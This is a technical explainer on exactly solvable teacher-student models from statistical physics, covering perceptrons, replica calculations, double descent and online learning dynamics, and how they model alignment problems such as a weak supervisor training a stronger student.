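# What solvable teacher-student models from statistical physics can and cannot teach AI alignment

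## What a teacher-student model is and how to write an alignment problem as one

A teacher-student model is a simplified learning problem in which a researcher fixes the right answer in advance and works out how close a learner comes to it. One neural network, the teacher, usually has random weights and labels a set of inputs. A second network, the student, sees the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and has to recover the rule from these examples. Because the researcher chose the rule, they can calculate the student's error on new inputs, and the calculation is often exact when the inputs have very many dimensions. According to Zdeborová's *Insights from exactly solvable high-dimensional models*, statistical physicists have studied exactly solvable networks for more than four decades. Since 2023, researchers have also built such models for AI alignment, the attempt to make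 AI systems do what people intend.

*Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) formally defines the teacher-student model. The teacher draws ground-truth values from one probability distribution, then generates data from another distribution that depends on those values. The student receives the data, plus any information about the two distributions that the researcher chooses to provide, and infers the values as precisely as it can.

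In the classical models, the teacher is both the rule to learn and the source of the labels, so every label is right unless the researcher adds noise. In alignment, a human who rates an AI system's outputs supplies labels but may be wrong about the rule, so the two roles need separate terms. The *target* is the true rule, and the *supervisor* is the fallible person or model whose labels the student trains on. The *student* is the model in training, and its *generalization error* is its average error on new inputs, measured against the target, not the supervisor.

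### The perceptron

The simplest student is the perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. It computes sign(w·x), where w is the list of weights and x is the input. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the output, so only the direction of w matters. If the target is also a perceptron, with weights w\*, the natural measure of what the student has learned is the *overlap* R, the cosine of the angle between w and w\*. R is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

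The error follows from R by a short piece of geometry. Suppose the inputs have no preferred direction, as when every component is an independent Gaussian number. Whether student and target agree on an input depends only on where that input falls in the plane that contains w and w\*. In this plane each perceptron has a boundary line at right angles to its weight vector, and the two lines cross at the same angle as the vectors, θ = arccos(R). Student and target disagree exactly on the inputs that lie between the lines, in two opposite wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ out of the full 2π, so the generalization error is

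ε = arccos(R)/π.

At R = 0 the student does no better than chance and errs half the time. The error falls to about 14% at R = 0.9, but even at R = 0.99 it is still about 4.5%. Close to R = 1 the error is approximately √(2(1 − R))/π, so reducing it tenfold requires reducing 1 − R a hundredfold.

So one number, R, describes a network with thousands of weights. Physicists call such a number an order parameter, and it is useful because it hardly fluctuates in high dimensions. Two random directions in N dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√N, or 0.01 for ten thousand weights, so an untrained student starts at R ≈ 0 almost regardless of its random initial weights. After training, two students that learned from different random samples of the same size typically have nearly the same R. In the *high-dimensional limit*, the number of dimensions N and the number of examples M grow together at a fixed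 ratio α = M/N, random fluctuations average out, and R becomes a definite function of α. Finding that function is the hard part, and the standard tool is the replica method, a calculation from the physics of disordered materials. The limit is a good guide at moderate sizes. Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, compared their equations for a perceptron problem with simulations at N = 10,000 and found close agreement.

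### Where the models come from

In the 1980s physicists asked how many random labels a perceptron can store. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida then asked what happens when the labels follow a rule, in *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (1989). Zdeborová and Krzakala trace the teacher-student setting to that paper. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed the idea into a general theory in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). They treated training as a random process with a temperature, and covered both rules that the student's architecture can reproduce and rules that it cannot. Later in the decade Saad and Solla derived exact equations for the course of training in networks with a hidden layer.

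According to the thesis *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), the physicists' work had almost no impact on machine learning, and research in this direction largely stopped in the late 1990s. Deep learning revived it. Its own practitioners ask whether such simplified models are useful. In *Teacher-student models*, Krzakala announced a review of recent examples and an attempt to answer that question.

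### Three alignment problems in these terms

**Oversight by a weaker supervisor.** Developers steer today's language models largely by rewarding behavior that human evaluators rate highly. This works while the evaluators can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check. In the study's experiments, a small language model takes the human's place and labels data for a larger one. The larger model might copy the small model's mistakes. It might also do better than the small model, because it already represents the task well and needs the labels only to indicate which task is wanted. This better outcome is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. A teacher-student model of the problem needs three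 weight vectors, for the target, the supervisor and the student, and the three overlaps between them. The target–supervisor overlap is given, and weak-to-strong generalization occurs if the target–student overlap ends up above it.

**Learning a reward from preferences.** People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so developers collect comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. They then use the scores to train other models or to select among those models' outputs. Suppose the true value of an answer is a weighted sum w\*·x of its features x. A rater who picks the better of two answers x and x′ reports the sign of w\*·(x − x′), so the rater is a perceptron whose input is the difference x − x′. If the features are Gaussian with no preferred direction, so is the difference, and a linear reward model with overlap R puts a fraction arccos(R)/π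 of random pairs in the wrong order. Real raters are inconsistent, so their choice is usually modeled as probabilistic, with errors more likely when the two answers are close in value.

**Generalization beyond the training data.** A model trained on correct labels can still fail on inputs unlike those in its training set. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, with correct solutions as labels. This often improved performance on puzzles somewhat harder than any in the training set, but on the hard ones, rated above 2000, the models did about as well as without the fine-tuning or slightly worse. In a teacher-student model, the target stays the same and the distribution of the inputs changes between training and test. Suppose that the target's weight vector has a part of length 0.9 in directions along which the training inputs vary, and a part of length 0.44 in directions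 along which they do not. A student whose weights start at zero can fit the training data without error and learn nothing about the second part. On new inputs that vary equally in every direction, its overlap with the target is 0.9 and its error is 14%. If the new inputs vary three times as strongly in the directions it did not learn as in the others, the same student's error is 31%, because the correct labels then depend more on the part of the target it is missing.

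### The modeller's choices

Modellers usually give the inputs independent Gaussian components, because w·x and w\*·x are then jointly Gaussian with correlation R, which is all the error formula needs. Such inputs are also a demanding test of learning from labels, since they contain no clusters or gaps that would hint at where the boundary lies. Real data do contain such hints, and it is unclear how well Gaussian inputs represent real data. Some models restore part of this structure. Wu and Sahai, who study a strong student under a weak teacher, keep Gaussian inputs but use a spiked covariance, in which certain directions vary much more than the rest. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) replaces the input numbers with tokens from a vocabulary, each with an embedding, and lets the network output a vector with d components. The error still depends on a single student–target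 overlap r, and for d = 1 it reduces to arccos(r)/π.

*The form of the target.* The cleanest choice is a target that the student could in principle match exactly, because any remaining error must then come from the data, the supervisor or the training. A student's architecture probably cannot represent human intentions exactly. *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* studies a standard example of this mismatch. The target computes w\*·x as before but reverses its answer whenever the sum lies between −a and a. An ordinary perceptron cannot represent this rule, so some error remains however many examples it sees. Higher overlap also no longer always means lower error. For a = 0.5, Urakami and colleagues' formulas put the lowest error at R = 0.905. Evaluating them gives an error of about 29% there, compared with 38% for a student perfectly aligned with the hidden direction. Before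 using overlap to compare students, one should therefore check that higher overlap means lower error for the target in question.

A network with *fixed features* trains only its last layer, while *feature learning* also changes the internal representation. Fixed features keep the mathematics close to linear regression and give "weak" and "strong" a simple meaning. For example, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with random fixed features and uses width to represent strength. Some empirical evidence supports this simplification. When Burns and colleagues froze their language models and trained only a linear classifier on top, weak-to-strong generalization followed qualitatively the same trends as with full fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower. With correct labels, the linear classifiers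 averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning.

Feature learning is worth modeling because deep networks seem to owe much of their success to it, as ICLR Blogposts' *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* points out, and because some alignment questions cannot be posed without it. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use both kinds of model. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, is enough to show that a student can correct for a teacher that regularized too little. They need a nonlinear target with several hidden directions to show that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and supply hard ones from its own pre-training.

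*How examples scale with dimension.* Classical statistics holds the number of unknowns fixed while the number of examples grows, so almost any sensible method does well. Fixing the ratio α = M/N instead keeps data scarce relative to what the student must learn, and sharp changes appear in this regime. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe a typical pattern with two thresholds in α. Below the lower one, no algorithm can recover the target, because the data do not contain enough information. Above the higher one, efficient algorithms succeed. Between them, the data contain enough information but extracting it is considerably harder, though in many problems the two thresholds coincide and this region is absent. The right ratio depends on the architecture. For a network with K hidden units, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) separates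 a regime with examples in proportion to N from one with examples in proportion to NK, the number of weights. A modeller who picks the wrong scale may find that the student learns nothing, or everything, and mistake this effect of scaling for a result about alignment.

The version space is the set of all weight vectors that agree with every training label. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) defines a Gibbs student as one drawn uniformly from this set. If the student also has the correct prior and labelling rule, the setting is Bayes-optimal, and the unknown teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another Gibbs student. The average overlap between two students therefore equals the average overlap between a student and the teacher, which greatly simplifies the calculation.

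Optimal Bayesian inference does as well as the data allow, so if it fails, no training method would have succeeded. Its success is weaker evidence, because a language model is not given the correct prior or a correct description of its supervisor's mistakes. A student with such a description could often just undo the mistakes. The alternative is to study a student that follows a definite training rule, and the choice of rule matters even for the perceptron. A Hebbian student's weight vector is the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A student that follows the perceptron rule corrects its weights until it gets every training label right. *Neural Networks* reports that the perceptron-rule student's error falls like 1/α, faster than the Hebbian student's, though it needs more computation. Gradient descent is closer to what laboratories do, but a result may hold for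 one learning rate and fail for another.

### Supervisors that err at random and supervisors that err in one direction

An alignment conclusion depends most on how the supervisor's errors are modeled. An annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button may be as accurate as one who always marks down long answers. In a perceptron model, the careless annotator reports the sign of w\*·x + σz, where w\* has length 1 and z is a new Gaussian random number for each example. The biased annotator reports the sign of v·x, where v is a fixed direction at some angle to w\*.

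For the noisy case, *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) gives the student's error as arccos(R/√(1 + σ²))/π. This is the rate at which the student disagrees with the noisy labels. A student with R = 1 has zero generalization error but still disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate equal to the supervisor's own error. With σ = 0.48, the supervisor errs on 14.4% of inputs. A biased supervisor whose overlap with the target is 0.9 has the same error rate, so a check of label accuracy could not distinguish the two supervisors.

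The Hebbian student's overlap R takes only a few lines to calculate. Under the noisy supervisor, each term in the student's sum points on average along w\*, and the noise multiplies the length of that average by 0.9. Random deviations from the average cancel as examples accumulate, so R = 1/√(1 + π/(1.62α)), which tends to 1 as α grows. Under the biased supervisor, the average term points along v. The deviations still cancel, but R = 0.9/√(1 + π/(2α)), which tends to 0.9.

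| Examples per dimension (α) | Student's error, noisy supervisor | Student's error, biased supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 14.4% |
| limit of many examples | 0% | 14.4% |

With more data, a student trained by a noisy supervisor becomes nearly perfect, whereas one trained by a biased supervisor becomes a nearly perfect copy of that supervisor. Modeling the supervisor's errors as only independent noise therefore builds in the conclusion that enough labels will overcome the supervisor's weakness, which matters when interpreting an optimistic result from such a model.

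Burns and colleagues found the same contrast on features taken from a language model. They trained linear classifiers to answer science questions, and gave the weak supervisors only a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The student then improved little on its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to one weak supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original performance, which means it removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's bias. They caution that random errors are easy to generalize past and poorly represent the human errors that matter for oversight.

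In an intermediate case, a supervisor can be wrong in a definite direction at every moment and still be harmless if the direction keeps changing. *Analysis of on-line learning* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2006) solves a model in which the supervisor is itself still learning from noisy data and keeps moving around the target. The student is trained only on the supervisor's labels. In the main example, the student ends with a lower error than the supervisor if its learning rate is below 0.58. As the learning rate goes to zero, the student's overlap with the target goes to 1, because small steps average over the supervisor's movements. This result depends on the networks being linear. When Urakami and colleagues replaced the target with the reversed rule described above, which neither supervisor nor student can represent, the student's advantage was only temporary and both ended with the same error.

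The student does not necessarily inherit every fixed error the supervisor makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear layer on frozen features. In the simplest case, the student projects the labels onto the set of functions it can represent, so it inherits all of the supervisor's error that lies inside that set and filters out the rest. The paper constructs two otherwise identical cases in which the supervisor's mean squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when the supervisor's large error lies outside the set and 6 when it lies inside. A model of oversight therefore has to specify which of the supervisor's mistakes the student can learn, as well as how accurate the supervisor is.

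## Calculating the error of a fully trained student

The Hebbian student's overlap took only a few lines to calculate because its weights are a plain sum over the training examples. Most training methods instead minimize a loss, and the resulting weights depend jointly on all the examples, usually with no formula for them. The replica method calculates the overlaps of a typical trained student without solving for its weights, and the error formula needs only those overlaps. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) breaks the calculation into six steps.

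### The replica method

The calculation starts from a probability distribution over students. Every possible weight vector w gets a factor exp(−βL(w)), where L(w) is its loss on the training set and β is a positive number that physicists call the inverse temperature. As β grows, the students with the lowest loss take over, and in the limit only fully trained students remain. The sum of all the factors,

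Z = ∫ exp(−βL(w)) dw,

is the partition function. Its logarithm is useful because it generates averages. Add a small multiple of some quantity to the loss, such as the overlap with the target, and the rate at which log Z changes gives the typical value of that quantity.

Z depends on the dataset, so the next step is to average over datasets. The average must be of log Z, because rare datasets can dominate the average of Z. Suppose that Z is e^N for almost all datasets but e^(3N) for a fraction e^(−N) of them. The average of Z is then about e^(2N), which is wrong for both groups, while the average of log Z is about N, the value for a typical dataset.

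Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, and the replica identity replaces them with averages of powers:

E[log Z] = lim (E[Zˢ] − 1)/s as s → 0.

It holds because Zˢ = exp(s log Z), which is close to 1 + s log Z when s is small. For a whole number s, Zˢ is the partition function of s copies of the student, called replicas, that all share the same training set.

The average of Zˢ is manageable because the examples are independent, so the average over a dataset of M examples is a one-example average raised to the power M. A Gaussian input x affects the result only through the target's sum w\*·x and the copies' sums. These s + 1 numbers are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances depend only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the overlaps between each copy and the target and between each pair of copies. The calculation therefore no longer has to track thousands of individual weights.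 *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) writes what remains as an integral over the matrix of overlaps. The copies are independent for any fixed dataset, but averaging over the dataset correlates them because they all learned from the same examples.

The integral also includes the number of weight vectors with each set of overlaps, which varies enormously. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10³⁶ has an overlap of 0.9 or more with the target. But students with high overlap fit the data better, so each contributes more to the integral, by a factor that also grows exponentially with N when M is proportional to N. The integrand therefore has the form exp(NΦ), where Φ depends only on the overlaps and on α, the number of examples per dimension. For large N, a single point, called the saddle point, dominates the integral, so calculating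 the integral reduces to finding a stationary point of Φ.

The number of overlaps depends on s, which is a problem because s has to go to zero. The usual solution is to assume *replica symmetry*, which means that every copy has the same overlap R with the target and every pair of copies has the same overlap q. Then s appears in the formulas as an ordinary number and can go to zero. This leaves a handful of equations for R, q and a few auxiliary quantities, which a computer solves quickly. For the perceptron, the error is then arccos(R)/π, as before.

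### How far to trust the result

Replica symmetry amounts to assuming that the overlap between two students drawn independently for the same dataset is nearly always the same. This is plausible when the low-loss students form one connected group, but it fails when they form separate clusters, because two students from the same cluster are more alike than two from different clusters.

The replica-symmetric calculation can be seriously wrong, as it is for the number of random labels that a perceptron with weights restricted to ±1 can store. For continuous weights, *Neural Networks* gives a replica-symmetric answer of 2 labels per weight. For ±1 weights, the corresponding calculation gives 4/π, or about 1.27. A value above 1 is impossible because N such weights have only 2^N settings, so they cannot reproduce typical random labels for more than N inputs. The accepted value is about 0.83.

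According to Loureiro, replica symmetry provably holds in two broad settings. One is Bayes-optimal inference, where the student uses the correct prior and labelling rule. The other is training with a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. Even in these settings, two steps of the method are heuristic. It swaps the order of the limits N → ∞ and s → 0, and it extends a formula derived only for whole-number s to fractional s.

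Mathematicians have since confirmed many of the predictions by other methods. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula for Bayes-optimal students whose target depends on the input through one weighted sum, with or without noise. Their proof covers the perceptron and settles decades-old conjectures. Researchers still use the replica method first and look for proofs later. For example, *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) applies it to simplified attention networks and describes it as non-rigorous but often provable afterwards. Replica computations fall short for deep networks in general, according to *Neural Networks*. Someone who builds a model with a non-convex loss should therefore compare the replica answer with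 simulations before using it to draw conclusions about alignment.

### A worked example: least squares

Linear regression is the easiest case to follow with numbers. The target is a weight vector w\* of length 1, the inputs are Gaussian with no preferred direction, and each label is w\*·x plus independent noise of variance 0.1. The student minimizes the squared error on its training set, with no penalty on large weights. Its generalization error is the mean squared difference between its output and the target's on new inputs, so a student whose weights are all zero has an error of 1. With these values, the formulas of Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, become

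error = (1 − α) + 0.1·α/(1 − α) for α < 1,

error = 0.1/(α − 1) for α > 1.

Below α = 1 there are fewer examples than weights, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the formula for this case describes the shortest of them. The training inputs span a random subspace that contains, on average, a fraction α of the target's squared length. The student misses the rest, which gives the term 1 − α. It also fits the noise, which gives the other term. Above α = 1 the inputs span every direction, so only the noise contributes to the error.

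| Examples per dimension (α) | Error from missing part of the target | Error from fitting noise | Total error | Wrong sign on new inputs | Total error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 27.7% | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 26.6% | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 40.3% | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.7% | 0.08 |

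Without a penalty, the error falls to 0.53 at α ≈ 0.68, rises without limit as α approaches 1, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. At α = 0.9 the student's squared error is no lower than that of a student that always outputs zero.

The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. When the number of examples is close to the number of weights, the student has just enough freedom to fit every label, including the noise, and some of that noise lies along these directions. Fitting even a little noise there takes a very large weight, which greatly increases the error on new inputs because they vary normally in every direction. Well below α = 1, many weight vectors fit the noise, and the one with the smallest norm has small weights. Well above α = 1, the noise in different examples mostly cancels.

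The size of the peak depends on how error is measured. Going from α = 0.5 to 0.9 raises the squared error from 0.60 to 1.00 but slightly lowers the rate of wrong signs, because the student's direction improves while its weight vector becomes too long. Closer to α = 1, the direction gets worse too. The sign column is the relevant one for a linear reward model that only has to rank answers, because the sign of the difference between two answers' scores decides which ranks higher.

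The formulas are exact only in the high-dimensional limit, but the corrections are small. With 100 dimensions and 90 examples, the expected error is 1.10 rather than the predicted 1.00, and with 1,000 dimensions and 900 examples, it is 1.01.

### The renormalized penalty

Random matrix theory gives the same formulas without replicas. It studies the sample covariance matrix, which records how much the training inputs vary in each direction. In the example, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but in a training set with α = 2 the variances along the matrix's principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9. At α = 1, the lowest reaches zero.

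Now add a penalty λ|w|² to the student's mean squared training error. The solution involves the sample covariance, which is random. A *deterministic equivalent* is a fixed matrix that gives the same answers in the high-dimensional limit. Atanasov and colleagues obtain it by putting the true covariance in place of the sample covariance and at the same time replacing λ with a larger number κ, the renormalized penalty. A student trained on limited data with penalty λ is then, on average, the same as one trained on unlimited data with penalty κ. For inputs with no preferred direction, κ solves

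κ = λ / (1 − 1/(α(1 + κ))).

As λ goes to zero, κ tends to 1/α − 1 when α is below 1, and to zero when α is above 1. Scarce data therefore has the effect of a penalty. At α = 0.5, a student trained without a penalty behaves, on average, as if it had a penalty of 1, and its average weights are half the target's.

Individual datasets scatter around this average, and the scatter produces the peak. With γ = 1/(α(1 + κ)²), the full error in the example is

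error = [κ²/(1 + κ)² + 0.1γ] / (1 − γ).

Without a penalty, γ reaches 1 at α = 1 and the denominator becomes zero. Any positive λ keeps γ below 1. With the best choice here, λ = 0.1/α, the peak disappears and each additional example reduces the error, which is 0.27 at α = 1 (last column of the table). A rise in error with more labels may therefore come from poorly chosen regularization in the student, and a modeller should rule this out before attributing the rise to the supervisor.

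When some input directions vary more than others, κ is also a cutoff. The student learns the target along directions whose variance is well above κ and misses it along those well below. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the missed part acts like label noise, and they give an example with repeated descents even though every label is correct. In an oversight model, the aspects of the supervisor's judgment that the student cannot yet learn would have the same effect as careless mistakes in the supervisor's labels.

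The average squared error on newly labelled inputs equals the training error times (κ/λ)². One can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, so the formula can predict this error without new labels. At α = 1 with λ = 0.1, the training error is 0.027 and the factor is 13.7. The predicted error on new labels is therefore 0.37, the sum of the generalization error of 0.27 and the label noise of 0.1. This estimate measures agreement with whoever supplies the labels. If a biased supervisor supplies them, the estimate contains no information about how far the supervisor is from the target.

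### Sudden transitions

In regression with the best penalty, the error declines smoothly, but in other models it jumps. The standard example is a perceptron with noiseless labels, a target whose weights are all ±1, and a student designed to use that fact. Barbier and colleagues confirm that the best possible student's error stays above zero up to α ≈ 1.249, then drops abruptly to zero. With 10,000 weights, that is about 12,490 examples.

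A counting argument shows where the jump comes from. Consider the wrong students with overlap R. Their number grows as exp(N·H), where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + R)/2. Each agrees with one label with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, so the average number that agree with the whole training set is

exp(N·[H + α·ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]).

Few candidates lie very close to the target, and their error shrinks only like the square root of 1 − R, so the data still eliminate them efficiently. At α = 1.249, the exponent is negative for every R between about 0.92 and 1. A student that agrees with all the labels is thus either the target itself or wrong on more than 12% of inputs. Since no such student has an error in between, the error has to jump to zero.

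The same count also shows why it matters to average log Z rather than Z. Averaging Z would predict a threshold of α ≈ 1.45, where the exponent first becomes negative for all R below 1. Between 1.249 and 1.45, a typical dataset already determines the target, but rare datasets that leave huge numbers of wrong students keep the average of Z high.

Even when the data determine the target, finding it can be hard. Checking all 2^N weight settings is infeasible for large N, and the best efficient method that Barbier and colleagues know of is generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), which repeatedly updates an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight. The overlap between GAMP's estimate and the target follows a simple recursion, whose fixed points are the stationary points of the replica formula. Between α ≈ 1.249 and α ≈ 1.493, the formula has its best value at perfect overlap and a second,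 inferior stationary point at partial overlap. GAMP starts without information about the target, and its overlap rises only as far as the inferior point. Above α ≈ 1.493 that point no longer exists, and GAMP recovers the target perfectly.

Barbier and colleagues call the interval between the two thresholds the *hard phase*. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing there. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still list as open whether message passing is optimal among efficient methods. The same situation occurs in magnets, where a state that is no longer the most favourable can persist because leaving it takes time exponential in the system's size. Loureiro uses such a magnet to show that the final state can depend on the initial one.

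A small change to the target can widen the gap. Suppose a label depends only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, set so that both labels are equally common. With ±1 weights, perfect learning becomes possible at α = 1, the minimum, since the weights contain N bits and each label carries at most one. GAMP does no better than guessing until α = 1.36 and needs α = 1.566 to find the rule. Barbier and colleagues also tried an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, which learned the rule only approximately and from considerably more data.

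### What this suggests about more oversight data

If oversight had a transition of this kind, a learning curve would be a poor guide to the value of further labels. A laboratory at α = 1.3 in the ±1 model already has enough labels to determine the target, yet its best practical method still makes errors. These errors would look the same as errors caused by uninformative labels. About 15% more data would fix them, but the laboratory could not predict this from the smooth part of the curve.

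If the labels come from a biased supervisor whose weights are also ±1, the student abruptly becomes an exact copy of the supervisor above α = 1.493 and makes all the same mistakes.

A language model probably won't show these numbers, or even a jump. The transition depends on details of the ±1 perceptron that have no obvious counterpart in a language model. When Barbier and colleagues drew the target's weights from a continuous distribution with some weights set to zero, the error fell smoothly and GAMP was optimal at every α. Perfect recovery also typically requires noiseless labels, which human raters do not provide. Finally, α is hard to define for a pretrained model, because neither the number of parameters nor the width of the layers is clearly the number of unknowns that the labels must determine.

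Transitions also occur in networks whose weights are not restricted to ±1. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* finds that the student's hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher once there are enough examples per parameter. The change can be gradual or abrupt, depending on the activation function and the amount of data. This model also has a hard phase, in which gradient descent with added noise takes exponentially long to reach the aligned state from an ordinary starting point. It does reach that state when it starts close to the teacher's weights.

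The starting point of training may be the most important difference for language models, because fine-tuning begins from pretrained weights. A barrier that stops a student trained from scratch might not matter if pretraining has already put the model near the desired solution. But pretraining could instead leave the model near a different solution that fits the labels almost as well, and the model could stay there even when the labels favour the desired one. The teacher-student calculation cannot show which case applies.

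The theory of hardness is less settled than thresholds quoted to three decimals suggest. One common kind of evidence for hardness comes from studying algorithms that can only request noisy averages over the dataset. Maleki and colleagues describe a case where this approach implies that recovering a hidden four-way array in p dimensions takes at least p³ samples, yet an efficient method based on eigenvalues or singular values succeeds with about p². They list how such gaps appear in modern learning systems as an open question.

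## Calculating the course of training

The replica method gives the error of a student that has finished training. We need equations that follow the student through time to calculate how long training takes, what the student learns first and whether it should have stopped earlier. These equations are simplest for *one-pass training*, in which the student uses each example for only one gradient step.

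### One-pass training

Take the linear regression example again, with a target of length 1, Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance s. For each new example the student adds (η/N)·(y − w·x)·x to its weights, where y is the label and η is the step size. The generalization error e is the squared distance between w and w\*. A step changes e in two ways. It moves the student towards the target, which on average lowers e by 2ηe/N. It also moves the student in a random direction, because one example is a noisy guide, and this raises e by η²(e + s)/N. Each change is tiny, so in the high-dimensional limit the fluctuations average out. With time t measured in examples per dimension,

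de/dt = −(2η − η²)e + η²s.

The error e settles at ηs/(2 − η), which is 0.033 for η = 0.5 and s = 0.1. For η above 2, the random part of each step outweighs the useful part, and the error grows exponentially. In the table, the weights start at zero and s = 0.1.

| Step size η | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 5 | Error at t = 20 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
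| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 205 | none |

Large steps learn faster at first but leave a higher final error, so it helps to shrink the step during training. The best step at each moment is η = e/(e + s), which makes the error eventually fall like s/t. At t = 20 the error is 0.0066, compared with 0.0053 for a least-squares fit to the same examples. With only two examples per dimension, the errors are 0.20 and 0.10. Using each example only once therefore raises the error much more when data are scarce than when they are plentiful.

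Saad and Solla (1995) extended this approach to networks with a hidden layer. They tracked the overlaps between each student unit and each target unit, and between each pair of student units. These overlaps are scaled dot products, not cosines, because the lengths of the weight vectors matter. On a fresh example, the weighted sums that reach the hidden units are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. The average effect of a training step therefore depends only on the current overlaps, which gives a closed set of ordinary differential equations. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) adds equations for the output weights. Equations of the same kind describe the RL perceptron, a model of learning from reward covered in a later section.

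ICLR Blogposts checked the equations against simulated training with 784 inputs and four target units. For a student with four units, the equations track 26 overlaps instead of 3,136 weights. The predictions followed the simulations closely, with small deviations where the error fell most steeply.

In one-pass training, each step uses a fresh sample, so the student cannot memorize its examples. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) points out that the method therefore performs stochastic gradient descent directly on the generalization error. Training of current language models is similar in that it uses most inputs only once or twice, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt note in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026).

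### Plateaus

In networks with a hidden layer, the error often falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time and then falls again. Saad and Solla traced this plateau to a symmetry. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged, so early in training all the student's units learn the same blend of the target's units.

Suppose the target has two hidden units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. Each unit applies an S-shaped function, the error function, to its weighted sum, and the network adds the two results. The student has the same form. A student that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 0.667. With small steps, the error at the plateau is 0.023, so the student has removed more than 96% of the error. But both of its units have the same weight vector, which points halfway between the target's two, at a cosine of 0.71 to each, so neither matches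 a unit of the target. Because the training curve is flat, the student could easily be mistaken for one that has learned all it can.

The symmetric state is unstable. If one student unit starts slightly closer to the first target unit than the other does, its lead grows exponentially until each unit has specialized. Random initial weights in N dimensions give a lead of about 1/√N, so the time needed to leave the plateau grows like log N. Going from a thousand dimensions to a million roughly doubles the plateau's length, measured in examples per dimension.

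The length of the plateau also depends on the target and the training rule. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the target's units are similar. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step according to how strongly the weights affect the output, has no plateau at low learning rates, however similar the units are. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives other learning rules that greatly shorten the plateau.

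All of these calculations assume a few hidden units. Zhou and colleagues instead let the width k grow in proportion to the input dimension. The number of overlaps then grows without limit, so they track the distribution of overlaps. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target. During this stage, no student unit is much closer to any one target unit than it would be by chance. Specialization begins after a number of examples that grows as kʳ/(log k)^(r−2), where r depends on the activation function and is at least 3. For r = 3 and a width around 1,000, doubling the width multiplies the examples needed by about seven, while the number of weights only quadruples.

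### Reused data

Human labels are much scarcer than text, so a developer has more reason to train on them repeatedly. The derivation of the overlap equations fails when examples are reused, because the weights already depend on a repeated example and the student's error on it is lower than on a new one. How much lower depends on every earlier step, so the current overlaps no longer determine what happens next.

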